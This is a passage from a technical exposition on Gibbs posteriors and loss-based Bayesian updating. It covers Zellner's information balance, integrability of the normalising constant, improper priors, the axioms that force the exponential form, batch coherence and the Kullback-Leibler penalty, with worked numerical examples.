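Zellner reached this objective for likelihoods without mentioning a decision or a loss. He counted m(x) as an output of the inference alongside ν, with the prior and the likelihood as inputs. He measured the information in each by the average of its logarithm under ν, and subtracted the inputs from the outputs:

Δ(ν) = ∫log ν dν + log m(x) − ∫[log π(θ) + log f(x;θ)] dν.

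The terms in ν and π combine into KL(ν,π), so this is the objective for the log loss with w = 1, plus the constant log m(x). By the identity, it equals the KL divergence of ν from the ordinary posterior, which is zero only when ν is that posterior. Zellner called Bayes's rule 100% efficient because it neither loses nor adds information.

Zellner proved this with the calculus of variations. Kullback, one of the discussants, pointed out that the proof was unnecessary, since the criterion was already a KL divergence and its minimum was well known. Zellner had kept the longer argument because it extends to other problems, such as those where the new distribution must stay within a given divergence of the prior.

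The exact balance of inputs and outputs is less significant than it seems, because it depends on counting log m(x) as an output. Leaving out that term would change the minimum from zero to −log m(x), but the same ν would achieve it. For any other loss, however poorly chosen, adding log Z to the objective also makes the minimum zero.

Bernardo objected to the likelihood term because the axioms of information theory lead to logarithms of probabilities. On this view, log π can measure information about θ and log m(x) can measure information about x, but a likelihood, viewed as a function of θ, isn't a probability distribution. Zellner replied with a normal example, in which the term gets smaller as ν becomes more spread out or moves away from the sample mean. He added that the same term appears when one writes out the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior. He thus showed that the term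 behaves sensibly, but not what it is information about.

Bernardo preferred to treat inference as a decision. A person reports a distribution ν and receives a score of A log ν(θ) + B(θ), with A positive, when the true value is θ. Bayes's rule gives the report with the highest expected score. This avoids the puzzle about information, but computing the expected score requires a joint distribution for θ and x, which someone with only a loss function doesn't have.

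Bernardo's objection would be even stronger against an arbitrary loss, since the absolute distance from θ to an observation, for example, is not obviously a measure of information. Bissiri and colleagues avoid the objection by calling the term a cost, but their approach requires a choice of scale. Zellner could add his terms without choosing one because they are all logarithms of probabilities or densities. A loss measured in pounds and a KL divergence have no common unit, so w is needed to put them on the same scale.

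Montcho, Rue and Filippone (2026) reversed Zellner's accounting in *Coherent Information Deletion* to work out how to remove data from a posterior. Statisticians need this for cross-validation, and machine-learning engineers need it when they have to delete someone's records from a trained model. For a Gibbs posterior, it means minimising the same objective with the sign of the unwanted loss reversed and the current posterior in place of the prior. Removing the 9 from the running example gives probabilities of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, the same as if the data had been only 1 and 2. This works only if the deletion uses the same w as the original update.

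### Other penalties give other posteriors

The derivation assumes a KL penalty, and the logarithm in that penalty produces the exponential in the Gibbs posterior. A different penalty gives a different update rule. Bissiri and Walker derive the rule for the chi-squared divergence, ∫(dν/dπ − 1)² dπ. With this penalty, the ratio of the posterior to the prior falls linearly as the loss rises, provided the losses don't vary too much. In the running example with w = 1, the probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 become 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6.

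Even reversing the arguments of the KL divergence changes the minimiser. Perlaza and colleagues show that with KL(π,ν) as the penalty, the posterior is proportional to π(θ)/(β + wℓ(θ,x)), where the constant β makes the probabilities sum to one. The probabilities are then 0.22, 0.65 and 0.13. Each of these distributions is the unique minimiser of its own objective, so being a minimiser doesn't distinguish the Gibbs posterior from the others. Bissiri and colleagues justify the choice of KL(ν,π) by their separate requirement about updating on two pieces of data in turn.

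## When the update exists: the integrability condition

The Gibbs posterior exists only if its normalising constant Z = ∫ exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} π(dθ) is finite and greater than zero. Bissiri and colleagues leave it to whoever chooses the loss to ensure this. Most common losses satisfy the condition automatically, but it can fail when the loss has no lower bound, as with many utilities, or when the prior has infinite total mass.

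Z is zero only if the loss is infinite at every value of θ, except possibly on a set with prior probability zero. Under the log loss, this means the data are impossible under all those values. Suppose the model is uniform between 0 and θ, the prior restricts θ to values below 5, and the observation is 7. Every candidate distribution then has an infinite expected loss, so the objective can't rank them. Bayes's rule fails here too, and the statistician has to change the model or the prior. If the loss is infinite at only some values, the posterior gives those values probability zero.

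### Why an infinite Z leaves no minimum

Bissiri and Walker proved in 2012 that the objective has a minimiser exactly when Z is finite. They assumed that the loss is never infinite, so Z is positive. If Z is also finite, the Gibbs posterior is the minimiser, by the identity from the previous section.

For the other direction, suppose that Z is infinite. Let Aₘ be the set of θ whose loss is above −m. On this set exp(−wℓ) is less than exp(wm), so the integral

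kₘ = ∫ exp{−wℓ(θ,x)} π(dθ), taken over Aₘ only,

is finite. Now apply the Gibbs formula on Aₘ and give everything outside it probability zero. Call the resulting distribution μₘ. On Aₘ its ratio to the prior is exp(−wℓ)/kₘ, and averaging the logarithm of this ratio gives

KL(μₘ,π) = −w∫ℓ dμₘ − log kₘ.

Adding the expected loss w∫ℓ dμₘ cancels the first term, so the objective at μₘ is −log kₘ. As m grows, Aₘ expands to cover every θ and kₘ rises towards Z, which is infinite, so the objective falls to −∞. For any truncated distribution, some wider one has a lower objective value, because the reduction in expected loss exceeds the increase in KL divergence.

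A finite Z is not quite enough. The version of the theorem in *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) also requires the integral of |wℓ| exp(−wℓ) under the prior to be finite. For example, take w = 1, the loss −θ, and a prior density proportional to exp(−θ)/θ² for θ > 1. The Gibbs formula gives the density 1/θ², which is a proper distribution with an infinite mean. Its expected loss is −∞ and its KL divergence from the prior is +∞, so the objective is undefined there. Other distributions give values arbitrarily close to −log Z, but none reaches it. With a proper prior, this can only happen at the largest learning rate for which Z is finite, so it rarely matters in practice.

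### Losses that can't fall without limit

If the loss is never negative, exp(−wℓ) is at most 1. Its average under a proper prior (one with total probability 1) is Z, so Z is also at most 1 and therefore finite for every data set and every learning rate. This covers the absolute, squared, Huber and capped losses. If the loss can be negative but never falls below −b, Z is at most exp(wb), which is also finite.

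The log loss for discrete data is never negative, because a probability can't exceed 1. For example, *A Bayesian quantile mixed model for bounded discrete outcomes* (2026) models memory-test scores, which are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and uses proper priors, so Z is finite whatever the scores are.

With continuous data, a density can exceed 1, so the log loss can be negative. But under Bayes's rule with a proper prior, m(x) is a probability density for the data, so it can be infinite only on a set of data with probability zero. For example, suppose x is normal with mean 0 and an unknown standard deviation σ, and the prior on σ is uniform between 0 and 1. The density at x = 0 is proportional to 1/σ, which has an infinite integral near σ = 0. Any other observation gives a finite m(x). In theory an observation of exactly zero never occurs, though an instrument that rounds small readings to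 zero would produce one quite often. A general loss has no such guarantee, because exp(−wℓ) needn't be a density for the data, and Z can be infinite for ordinary observations.

### A linear utility

Suppose θ is the stake in a bet, with negative values for betting against, and x is the return per unit staked. The utility is θx, so the loss is −θx, which has no lower limit.

With an N(0,1) prior, the exponent of the Gibbs posterior is wxθ − θ²/2. Completing the square turns this into −(θ − wx)²/2 + w²x²/2. The posterior is therefore normal with mean wx and variance 1, and Z is exp(w²x²/2). If w = 1 and x = 2, the posterior is the prior shifted two units to the right, and Z is about 7.4.

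A Cauchy prior, with density proportional to 1/(1 + θ²), has much heavier tails. Multiplying its density by exp(wxθ) gives a function that grows without limit on one side, so Z is infinite for every positive w and every nonzero x. If x is positive, the prior restricted to positive stakes has a KL divergence of only log 2 (about 0.69) from the full prior, but its expected utility is infinite. The same is true of the prior restricted to stakes above 100, with a larger but still finite KL divergence. Even if we admit such candidates, the objective equals −∞ for all of them, so minimizing it doesn't single one out.

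A Laplace prior, ½ exp(−|θ|), is an intermediate case. Here Z is 1/(1 − w²x²) if w|x| is below 1, and infinite otherwise. At w = 1, the update exists for a return of 0.9 but not for a return of 1.1, so the statistician can't be sure before seeing the data that it will exist. Lowering w to 0.5 makes the update exist for a return of 1.1 too. With a proper prior, lowering w never makes a finite Z infinite, because exp(−w′ℓ) is at most 1 + exp(−wℓ) for any positive w′ below w. But no positive w is low enough for the Cauchy prior. Limiting the stake is more reliable, because the loss then has a lower bound for any given return.

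### An update that fails at the third observation

The condition must hold for the accumulated loss, so checking one observation at a time isn't enough. For example, if the loss is −θ²/2 for every observation, whatever its value, and the prior is normal with mean 0 and variance 2, the precision (one divided by the variance) starts at 0.5 and falls by w with each observation. After n observations it is 0.5 − wn. At w = 0.2, the precision is 0.3 after one observation, 0.1 after two and −0.1 after three, so the first two updates exist but the third does not, because a normal distribution needs positive precision.

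| Observations | Precision | Variance | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 2.24 |
| 3 | −0.1 | none | infinite |

The first two updates look fine, except that the posterior gets wider. At the third, the exponent becomes 0.05θ², and exp(0.05θ²) has an infinite integral, so the posterior does not exist. A smaller w only delays this to a later update.

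In the 2012 paper, Bissiri and Walker define an admissible loss as one for which a minimiser exists after any number of pieces of information, but the condition in Theorem 2 covers only a single piece. The loss above, with w = 0.2, satisfies this condition but fails the definition. The theorem's formula also multiplies the loss by k, the constant in front of the KL penalty, when it should divide by k. Neither error affects the theorem's main conclusion about the KL divergence, because the proof of that part uses a prior on two values, for which Z is always finite.

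A joint update can also exist when one of the individual updates doesn't. With the linear utility, a Laplace prior and w = 1, a return of 1.1 has no update on its own. If the next return is −0.5, the total is 0.6, and updating on both at once gives Z = 1.56. Batch coherence requires sequential and joint updating to agree, but here sequential updating fails at the first observation.

### Improper priors

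An improper prior, such as the flat prior π(θ) = 1 on the whole line, has an infinite integral. Bissiri and colleagues mention that flat priors are possible when the range of θ is bounded, which makes them proper. On an unbounded range, the formula can still give a proper posterior if the loss rises quickly enough. With a flat prior and one observation x, the absolute loss gives Z = 2/w, and the squared loss gives a normal posterior with mean x and variance 1/(2w). *Inconsistency between Frequentist and Bayesian inference* (2026) sets out the usual defence of an improper prior, which is that it gives the limit of the answers from a sequence of proper priors. For the squared loss, the posterior from an N(0,τ²) prior approaches the flat-prior posterior as τ grows.

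Losses that rise slowly are more likely to give an infinite Z. The log loss for a Cauchy model is log(1 + (θ − x)²) plus a constant, and under a flat prior Z is finite only if wn is greater than 1/2. Lowering w can therefore make Z infinite, and adding data can make it finite again, the reverse of the previous example. If we cap the absolute loss at 5, exp(−wℓ) never falls below exp(−5wn), so a flat prior gives an infinite Z however many observations there are. Losses that level off also don't correspond to a density for the data, a problem that Jewson and Rossell (2021) address in *General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models*. But the update only needs a finite integral over θ, which a proper prior provides. With some improper priors, no amount of data makes Z finite. *On Bayesian Data Analysis* (2010) gives the example of a prior exp(θ²) with Cauchy observations,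 whose likelihood falls too slowly to offset it.

Raha, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had to check this condition in *Bayesian Graphical Models under Positivity Constraints*, where they estimate the inverse of a covariance matrix with flat priors on the inverse's diagonal entries. For a single variable, their loss per observation is ½sω² − ω, where ω is the inverse variance and s is the average squared observation. If s is positive, the squared term dominates for large ω, so Z is finite. If every observation is zero, the loss is −ω, so Z is infinite. They prove that, for any number of variables, Z is finite as long as no variable is zero in every observation.

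Running a Markov chain sampler may not reveal that Z is infinite. The sampler compares the posterior density at different points, so Z cancels and the program still runs. Raha and colleagues cite work by Hobert and Casella showing that the output can look normal even then.

Under an improper prior, the KL term no longer measures a distance from the prior, though Perlaza and colleagues show that the Gibbs posterior is still the unique minimiser if Z is finite. For a flat prior, the term is ∫ν log ν, the negative of the differential entropy, which decreases without limit as ν spreads out. It is −1.42 for a normal distribution with variance 1 and −3.72 for one with variance 100. Its level is also arbitrary, because writing the flat prior as 10 instead of 1 subtracts log 10 from the term for every candidate. This doesn't change the differences between candidates, which are all that matter for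 the minimisation.

*Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) argues that an infinite Z needn't stop the updating. Take the Haldane prior for a coin's probability p of heads, which is proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)). After three heads and no tails, multiplying by the likelihood gives p²/(1 − p), which has an infinite integral near p = 1. If we keep this function and the next toss is tails, the product is p², which normalises and has a mean of 3/4. Updating once on all four tosses gives the same answer. This is a reasonable defence of the multiplication, and it applies equally to the two returns above. It is less useful to someone who justifies the Gibbs posterior as the minimiser of an objective, because that objective has no minimiser while Z is infinite.

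### A posterior for a target that doesn't exist

The loss x²/(2σ²) for an unknown spread σ, which McAlinn and Takanashi discuss, is never negative, but it has no finite minimiser and, under a flat prior, no posterior. As σ grows, exp(−wx²/(2σ²)) rises towards 1, so its integral is infinite. The objective also has no minimum. For a uniform distribution on σ between M and 2M, the expected-loss term is wx²/(4M²) and the KL term is −log M. Increasing M lowers both, the second without limit. More data don't help, because they only replace x² with the sum of squares.

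The full normal log loss, as Jewson and Rossell write it, also contains ½ log(2πσ²), which penalises large values of σ. With that term and n observations, the exponential falls off like σ^(−wn) as σ grows, so Z is finite when wn > 1 (at w = 1, two or more observations), provided the observations aren't all zero.

Without the logarithm, a proper prior makes Z finite, but the posterior's peak keeps moving to larger σ as data accumulate. Suppose the prior density is exp(−σ) and w = 1. The posterior is proportional to exp(−σ − S/(2σ²)), where S is the sum of the squared observations. It peaks at the cube root of S, where the slope of the exponent is zero. If the true standard deviation is 1, S is about n, so the peak is near 10 after 1,000 observations and near 100 after a million. With the logarithm restored, the peak stays close to 1.

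The linear utility has the same defect under a normal prior. The posterior mean is w times the sum of the returns, so it keeps moving away from zero unless the average return is zero. Z is finite at every stage in both examples, so the statistician has to check separately that the risk has a minimum.

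## The axioms that force the exponential form

So far the exponential in the Gibbs posterior has come from the logarithm in the KL penalty, and a different penalty would give a different rule. Bissiri and colleagues also derive the Gibbs posterior without a penalty or minimisation. In Theorem 1 of their 2016 paper, they make five assumptions about an unknown rule ψ that turns a loss and a prior into a posterior. Any rule that satisfies all five must be the Gibbs formula for some positive w.

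### The five assumptions

Here ψ(ℓ,π) is the posterior, ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the losses on two observations as functions of θ, and c is a constant. For a set A of θ values with positive prior probability, π_A is the prior restricted to A and divided by π(A).

1. Updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating once on the sum of their losses: ψ(ℓ₂, ψ(ℓ₁,π)) = ψ(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂, π). This is batch coherence.
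2. Updating commutes with restricting to a subset. Updating π_A gives the same result as updating π and then restricting the posterior to A: ψ(ℓ,π_A) = ψ(ℓ,π)_A.
3. A larger loss lowers probability. If ℓ₁ > ℓ₂ everywhere in A and ℓ₁ = ℓ₂ outside it, then A has a lower probability under ψ(ℓ₁,π) than under ψ(ℓ₂,π).
4. A constant loss changes nothing: ψ(c,π) = π.
5. Adding a constant to the loss changes nothing: ψ(ℓ + c, π) = ψ(ℓ,π).

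The running example illustrates the second assumption. With the absolute loss and w = 1, the posterior probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 are 0.245, 0.665 and 0.090. If 4 is then ruled out, rescaling gives 0.269 for 1 and 0.731 for 2. Ruling out 4 at the start instead gives 1 and 2 a prior of 1/2 each, and updating on their losses of 9 and 8 gives the same probabilities.

The fifth assumption follows from the first and fourth. By batch coherence, adding c to a loss is the same as making a second update with the constant loss c, and a constant loss has no effect.

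### The proof in odds

Start with two values, a and b. The prior odds t = π(a)/π(b) describe the prior completely, and by the fifth assumption only the loss difference l = ℓ(a) − ℓ(b) matters. The posterior odds are therefore some function φ(l,t). The fourth assumption gives φ(0,t) = t, and batch coherence gives

φ(l + h, t) = φ(l, φ(h,t)).

The five assumptions don't force the exponential form when the parameter can take only two values. One counterexample is the rule that cubes the log odds, subtracts l, and takes the cube root to get the new log odds. It satisfies all five assumptions because the restriction assumption is trivially true in this case. Starting from even odds, one observation with l = −1 raises the odds to 2.72, and a second raises them to 3.53. The Gibbs rule with w = 1 would give 2.72 and then 7.39.

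A third value c' rules this out. Let t be the prior odds of a against b and s the prior odds of b against c', so the odds of a against c' are ts. Let l and h be the corresponding loss differences, so the difference between a and c' is l + h. By restriction, we can update each pair as if the third value didn't exist. The posterior odds must also multiply, which gives

φ(l + h, ts) = φ(l,t) φ(h,s).

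Setting h = 0 gives φ(l,ts) = φ(l,t)s, and setting t = 1 in that gives φ(l,s) = φ(l,1)s. So a given loss difference multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the odds were beforehand. The cube-root rule does not satisfy this, because its first observation multiplied the odds by 2.72 and its second by 1.30.

The factor is g(l) = φ(l,1). Batch coherence gives g(l + h) = φ(l,g(h)) = g(l)g(h), so the factor for a difference of 2 is g(1)², the factor for 1/2 is √g(1), and in general g(l) = g(1)^l for every fraction l. Because g falls as l rises, by the third assumption, the same formula must hold for the values between the fractions, and g(1) must lie between 0 and 1. Writing g(1) as exp(−w) gives posterior odds of exp(−wl)t for every pair of values, which are the odds of the Gibbs posterior.

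Setting t = s = 1 in the three-value equation gives g(l + h) = g(l)g(h), so the last step of the proof doesn't need batch coherence, although Bissiri and colleagues say it plays a key role in the argument. Given the other three assumptions, either batch coherence or the fifth assumption is enough to force the exponential form. The restriction assumption is much harder to replace, because without it the proof can't get beyond two values.

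### Where the learning rate enters

The learning rate appears at the end, as another way to write g(1), the factor by which a loss difference of one unit multiplies the odds. The assumptions only require this factor to lie between 0 and 1. If a rule ψ satisfies the assumptions, so does the rule that doubles every loss before applying ψ.

Under these assumptions, a single judgement determines all the others. In the running example, the loss of the value 2 is one unit below that of 1 and two units below that of 4. Suppose a statistician judges that these data should double the odds of 2 against 1. Then w is log 2, about 0.69, and the data must quadruple the odds of 2 against 4. The posterior probabilities of 1, 2 and 4 are 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. The same w must also apply to every other prior and data set, so the theorem does not cover a learning rate chosen from the data.

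### How far the result reaches

Theorem 1 covers a θ with three possible values. Bissiri and colleagues argue that the update rule shouldn't depend on how many values θ can take, so the unique rule for three values is the only candidate for a general rule. They also say the proof extends easily to countably many values, which is plausible because it compares values in pairs. The method doesn't carry over directly to a continuous θ, because each value has probability zero and the odds between any two are 0/0. *On general Bayesian inference using loss functions* (Bissiri and Walker, 2019) extends the result to subsets of the real line.

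When the parameter can take infinitely many values, the theorem must also exclude any combination of loss and prior that makes the normalising constant Z infinite. In that case, the assumptions still determine the odds between every pair of values, but no probability distribution has those odds.

*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2026) adapts the five assumptions to possibility functions. A possibility function gives each value of θ a number between 0 and 1 that measures how compatible it is with the information. The largest of these numbers must be 1, whereas probabilities must total 1. The result is again π(θ) exp{−wℓ(θ,x)}, now divided by its largest value. If all three values in the running example start with possibility 1, they end with 0.37, 1 and 0.14. The third assumption has to allow equality here, because the best value keeps its possibility of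 1 when its loss rises slightly. So the exponential comes from the way odds combine, and the five assumptions give no reason to represent uncertainty by probabilities.

### An update from the prior and the loss alone

Bissiri and colleagues acknowledge that their argument relies partly on the idea that an update must exist. The statistician has a well-defined target, a prior about it and new information, so it seems reasonable to expect a posterior. But assuming a rule ψ(ℓ,π) goes further, because it requires two data sets with the same losses to give the same posterior, even if they differ in other ways.

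This is a strong requirement even for the mean. Suppose ten observations average 5. Under squared loss, the difference between the total losses of θ and θ′ is

10(θ − 5)² − 10(θ′ − 5)²,

however widely the observations are spread. Any rule that satisfies the fifth assumption must therefore treat five observations at 4.9 and five at 5.1 exactly like five at −45 and five at 55. With a flat prior and w = 1, the Gibbs posterior has a standard deviation of 0.22 in both cases. The usual standard error of the mean is about 0.03 for the first data set and 17 for the second.

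Ordinary Bayes with a normal model of known variance has the same property, but there the statistician has claimed to know the spread. Someone who chose a loss to avoid modelling the data has not claimed this. Letting w depend on the spread would help, but the update would then no longer depend only on the prior and the loss.

### The restriction assumption

Restriction makes two assumptions. The first seems harmless, that it doesn't matter whether we learn that θ can't be 4 before or after we see the data. The second is that we respond to that news by removing the value and rescaling the remaining probabilities in proportion, which is ordinary conditioning on the event that θ lies in A. The theorem therefore assumes Bayesian conditioning for one kind of information and extends it to losses.

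Proportional rescaling is easy to defend for a belief, since learning that θ isn't 4 gives no information about whether 1 or 2 is more likely. The case for it is less obvious if the posterior is a randomised choice among actions, as McAlinn and Takanashi interpret it. An agent who sometimes picks 4 might always replace it with 2 when 4 isn't available. All of 4's probability should then go to 2, so in the running example 1 and 2 would have probabilities 0.245 and 0.755, instead of the 0.269 and 0.731 that proportional rescaling gives.

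The proof also uses a stronger assumption than the one stated. As written, ψ(ℓ,π_A) still includes the losses of values outside A, but the proof doesn't use them when updating a pair of values. Houssineau and Chérief-Abdellatif state explicitly that the assumption excludes rules in which the relative update of two values depends on the losses of other values.

Some sensible-looking procedures have such a dependence. For example, an analyst might divide every loss by the range of the losses so that units don't matter. In the running example the range is 2, and the data multiply the odds of 2 against 1 by exp(1/2), or 1.65. If the analyst drops the value 4 beforehand, the range is 1 and the factor is 2.72. Some penalties other than KL also give updates that satisfy batch coherence but break restriction, so the choice of penalty depends partly on whether we accept restriction.

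### Losses that don't add up

The first assumption states batch coherence in terms of the sum of two losses, which is the right loss for the combined data only if the loss is additive.

One of the examples in the 2016 paper fails this condition. Bissiri and colleagues use a Gibbs posterior to divide data into clusters, where the loss of a division is the sum of squared distances from each point to the mean of its cluster. Put two points x₁ and x₂ in one cluster. Each is half the gap between them away from their mean, so the loss is

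2 × ((x₁ − x₂)/2)² = ½(x₁ − x₂)².

Suppose the points are 0 and 4, w is 1/4, and the prior gives equal probability to one cluster and two. If the points arrive together, the single cluster has a loss of 8 and a posterior probability of 0.12. If they arrive separately, each point is its own mean, so the losses add up to zero and the probability stays at 0.5.

Their actual data were the Republican vote shares of 16 southern states in the 18 presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. They grouped the states and divided the years into periods, and the most probable arrangement had three groups and three periods. With this loss, a single election gives no information about how to divide the years, because it belongs to only one period under any division. Adding up losses computed separately for each election would therefore show nothing about when voting changed.

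The loss in their cancer study has the same feature. At each death, the Cox partial likelihood compares the patient who died with everyone still at risk. A patient observed alone is the only one at risk, so that patient's probability of being the one who died is 1 and the loss is zero whatever the coefficients are. The loss adds across deaths within a fixed group of patients, provided each term uses the patients still at risk at that time, but it doesn't add across patients. If the losses for two hospitals are computed separately and summed, no patient in one is compared with a patient in the other, which amounts to giving each hospital its own baseline hazard.

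One remedy is to let the loss on new data depend on the old data. The second point in the clustering example would then contribute ½(x₁ − x₂)² given the first, and the contributions would sum to the right total. Ordinary Bayes does the same for dependent observations by using the probability of x₂ given x₁ and θ. But any loss can be split up this way, so additivity no longer restricts the choice of loss. The statistician also has to keep the old data, because the current posterior isn't enough to process the next observation.

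Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference*, let the loss depend on current beliefs instead. They study the case where one data set is trustworthy and the model for a second is doubtful. A "cut" prevents the second data set from influencing a parameter that both share. The loss that produces the cut posterior contains an average over the current distribution of the other parameters, so it changes as data arrive. They prove that the losses add up if the loss for each batch is computed from the beliefs held at that moment, and that the Gibbs posterior then satisfies batch coherence. They admit this has "a circular feeling", because the definition of additivity already relies on a rule for updating those beliefs.

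### One data set as one piece of information

Bissiri and Walker (2012) wrote about pieces of information, not observations, so a simpler reply is to treat the whole data set as one piece, with a single loss, and ask for batch coherence only between separate data sets. Rigon, Herring and Dunson (2020) take this approach in *A generalized Bayes framework for probabilistic clustering*. They fix the number of clusters K in advance and define the target as the division with the smallest expected loss over repetitions of the entire data set.

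The posterior for a given data set is then well defined, but batch coherence no longer constrains how it builds up within that data set. When another point arrives, the statistician must restart from the original prior. The old posterior couldn't serve as the new prior anyway, because it covers divisions of n points and the new prior must cover divisions of n + 1.

The target is also less well defined. Suppose the points are independent draws from one distribution with variance σ². The expected sum of squares in a cluster of m points is (m − 1)σ², so every division of n points into K clusters has the same expected loss, (n − K)σ². The posterior then measures confidence about a target that the data-generating process doesn't single out. The definition works better when the points are particular units with their own means, such as states whose voting we can imagine repeating. The target then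 groups units with similar means, as long as their variances are equal. But many users of clustering have a sample of unlabelled points, for which the definition doesn't identify a target.

Others are willing to give up batch coherence. Schmon, Cannon and Knoblauch (2020), in *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation*, call the 2016 definition of coherent updating restrictive. *Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) allows posteriors that break it, on the grounds that its appeal depends on trusting the prior and having enough computing power. When computing power is limited, for example, a statistician who replaces the posterior with a normal approximation after every batch will generally get a different result from one who approximates once at the end, even if both use the same loss. But someone with a reliable prior and a small problem has neither reason to give up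 coherence, and would find it odd if the answer depended on how a data file was split.

### Batch coherence and dynamic consistency

Ordinary conditioning has a different defence, dynamic consistency, which requires that a plan made before the data arrive, such as "if the coin lands heads, accept the bet", still be the preferred choice when the coin does land heads. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) calls this the primary justification for Bayesian updating. It shows that people who maximise expected utility and adopt new probabilities after each event must follow Bayes's rule to be dynamically consistent. *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world* (Ghirardato, 2002) gives a joint set of axioms for expected utility and Bayesian updating.

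A rule can satisfy batch coherence without being dynamically consistent. For example, suppose the earlier coin, which is equally likely to be fair or to land heads two times in three, comes with a bet that goes ahead only if the first toss is heads. The bet pays £1 if the coin is biased and costs £1.25 if it is fair. Before the toss, there is a 1/3 chance that the coin is biased and lands heads, and a 1/4 chance that it is fair and lands heads. Planning to accept the bet therefore has an expected value of 1/3 − 1.25/4, or about two pence, while planning to decline has an expected value of zero.

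After heads, Bayes's rule gives odds of 4/3 in favour of the biased coin, which exceed the 1.25 needed to make the bet worthwhile, so the person accepts it as planned. A Gibbs posterior with the log loss and w = 1/2 gives odds of only √(4/3), or 1.15, so the person turns down the bet they had planned to accept. Yet this posterior satisfies all five assumptions. Batch coherence compares two ways of processing the same data and does not involve plans made before the data arrived.

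In the coin example, we can calculate the value of the plan because we know the probability of heads under each hypothesis. A statistician with only a loss usually can't do this. Nobody can then show that a Gibbs posterior contradicts an earlier plan, but the statistician can't use dynamic consistency to defend it either. McAlinn and Takanashi say that dynamic consistency is "replaced, not preserved" in loss-based updating. They also point out that an additive loss gives the same posterior whatever the order of the data, but this doesn't mean that the statistician regards different orders as equally probable, because there may be no joint probability distribution over the data.

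Dynamic consistency can conflict with the idea that an update depends only on earlier beliefs and new information. Hanany and Klibanoff discuss an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on black than on red, but would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow", because they know the chance of winning the bets they prefer. Suppose they then learn that the drawn ball isn't yellow. Both choices become a choice between black and red, but keeping to the original plan means choosing black in the first case and red in the second. Their beliefs and the news are the same in both cases, so the update must also depend on which bets were on offer.

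## Why the penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

The five assumptions lead to the exponential formula without any penalty. They don't explain why someone who minimises w∫ℓ dν + KL(ν,π) should use KL and not some other measure of distance from the prior. Bissiri and colleagues answer that batch coherence requires it. The proof goes back to Theorem 2 in the 2012 paper by Bissiri and Walker, which covers the f-divergences. These are penalties of the form

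D(ν,π) = ∫ g(dν/dπ) dπ, with g convex and g(1) = 0.

An f-divergence is the average, under the prior π, of a function g applied to the ratio of each θ's probability under the new distribution ν to its probability under π. The choice g(t) = t log t gives KL(ν,π), and g(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Bissiri and Walker proved that if updating on observations one after another gives the same result as updating on them all at once, for every prior and every loss, then the f-divergence must be a positive multiple of KL(ν,π).

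### The condition at the minimum

Let ν minimise w∫ℓ dν + D(ν,π), and write r(θ) for the ratio of its probability at θ to the prior's. Moving a small amount of probability ε from θ to θ′ changes the expected-loss term by εw[ℓ(θ′,x) − ℓ(θ,x)] and the penalty by about ε[g′(r(θ′)) − g′(r(θ))]. At a minimum these two changes must cancel, because otherwise moving probability in one direction or the other would lower the objective. The sum

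wℓ(θ,x) + g′(r(θ)) = c

is therefore the same for every θ that keeps some probability. The constant c makes the probabilities sum to one.

For KL, g′(t) = log t + 1, so r(θ) = exp{c − 1 − wℓ(θ,x)}, which gives the Gibbs posterior. For chi-squared, g′(t) = 2(t − 1), so r(θ) = 1 + (w/2){ℓ̄ − ℓ(θ,x)}, where ℓ̄ is the average loss under the prior.

### The same evidence twice

Take two equally likely values, a and b, with w = 1, and an observation whose loss is 0 at a and 1 at b. The average loss is 1/2, so updating with the chi-squared penalty multiplies the probability of a by 1.25, which raises it to 0.625. A second identical observation multiplies it by 1.1875, which gives 0.742. But if both observations arrive together, the losses are 0 and 2, and the probability of a is 0.750. With the KL penalty, the probability of a is 0.881 whether the observations arrive separately or together.

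The gap between 0.742 and 0.750 grows with more observations. Updating on four such observations in turn brings the probability of a to 0.906, while updating on all four at once brings it to exactly 1. With a larger loss, the chi-squared formula gives b a negative probability. For example, if the losses are 0 and 5, it multiplies the probability of b by −0.25. The true minimum is then at the edge, where b has probability zero. Bissiri and Walker state in a worked example that no minimiser exists in such a case, but in their proof of Theorem 2 they correctly treat the edge point as a minimiser.

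No later evidence can undo that zero, because an f-divergence update never gives probability to a value that its prior rules out. Suppose the next observation reverses the losses, to 5 for a and 0 for b. Updating on both observations at once leaves a and b at 1/2 each, because the losses cancel, but updating on one at a time gives probability 1 to whichever value the first observation favours. Under the Gibbs posterior, the probability of a rises to 0.993 after the first observation and returns to 0.5 after the second. Bissiri and Walker use a pair of opposed observations like this to show that batch coherence requires g′(t) to fall to −∞ as t approaches zero. Otherwise a large enough finite loss could permanently eliminate a value.

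### The proof on two values

The rest of the proof also needs only two values. Let p₀ be the prior probability of a, p₁ its probability after the first observation, and p₂ its probability after the second. Applying the condition at the minimum to a and b and subtracting gives, for the first update,

g′(p₁/p₀) − g′((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = w[ℓ₁(b) − ℓ₁(a)].

The second update satisfies the same equation with p₁ and p₂ in place of p₀ and p₁, and ℓ₂ in place of ℓ₁. Updating at once satisfies it with p₀ and p₂ and the sum of the two losses. If the two routes lead to the same p₂, the right-hand sides of the first two equations add up to that of the third, so the left-hand sides must too:

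g′(p₂/p₀) − g′((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₀)) = g′(p₁/p₀) − g′((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) + g′(p₂/p₁) − g′((1 − p₂)/(1 − p₁)).

The losses have now dropped out. Since the theorem allows every loss, some pair of losses produces any p₁ and p₂ between 0 and 1, and the equation has to hold for all of them. Write x for p₁/p₀ and y for p₂/p₁, so that p₂/p₀ is xy. Now keep x and y fixed and let p₀ shrink towards zero. Then p₁ and p₂ shrink as well, and the three ratios that involve b all approach 1. What remains is

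**g′(xy) = g′(x) + g′(y) − g′(1).**

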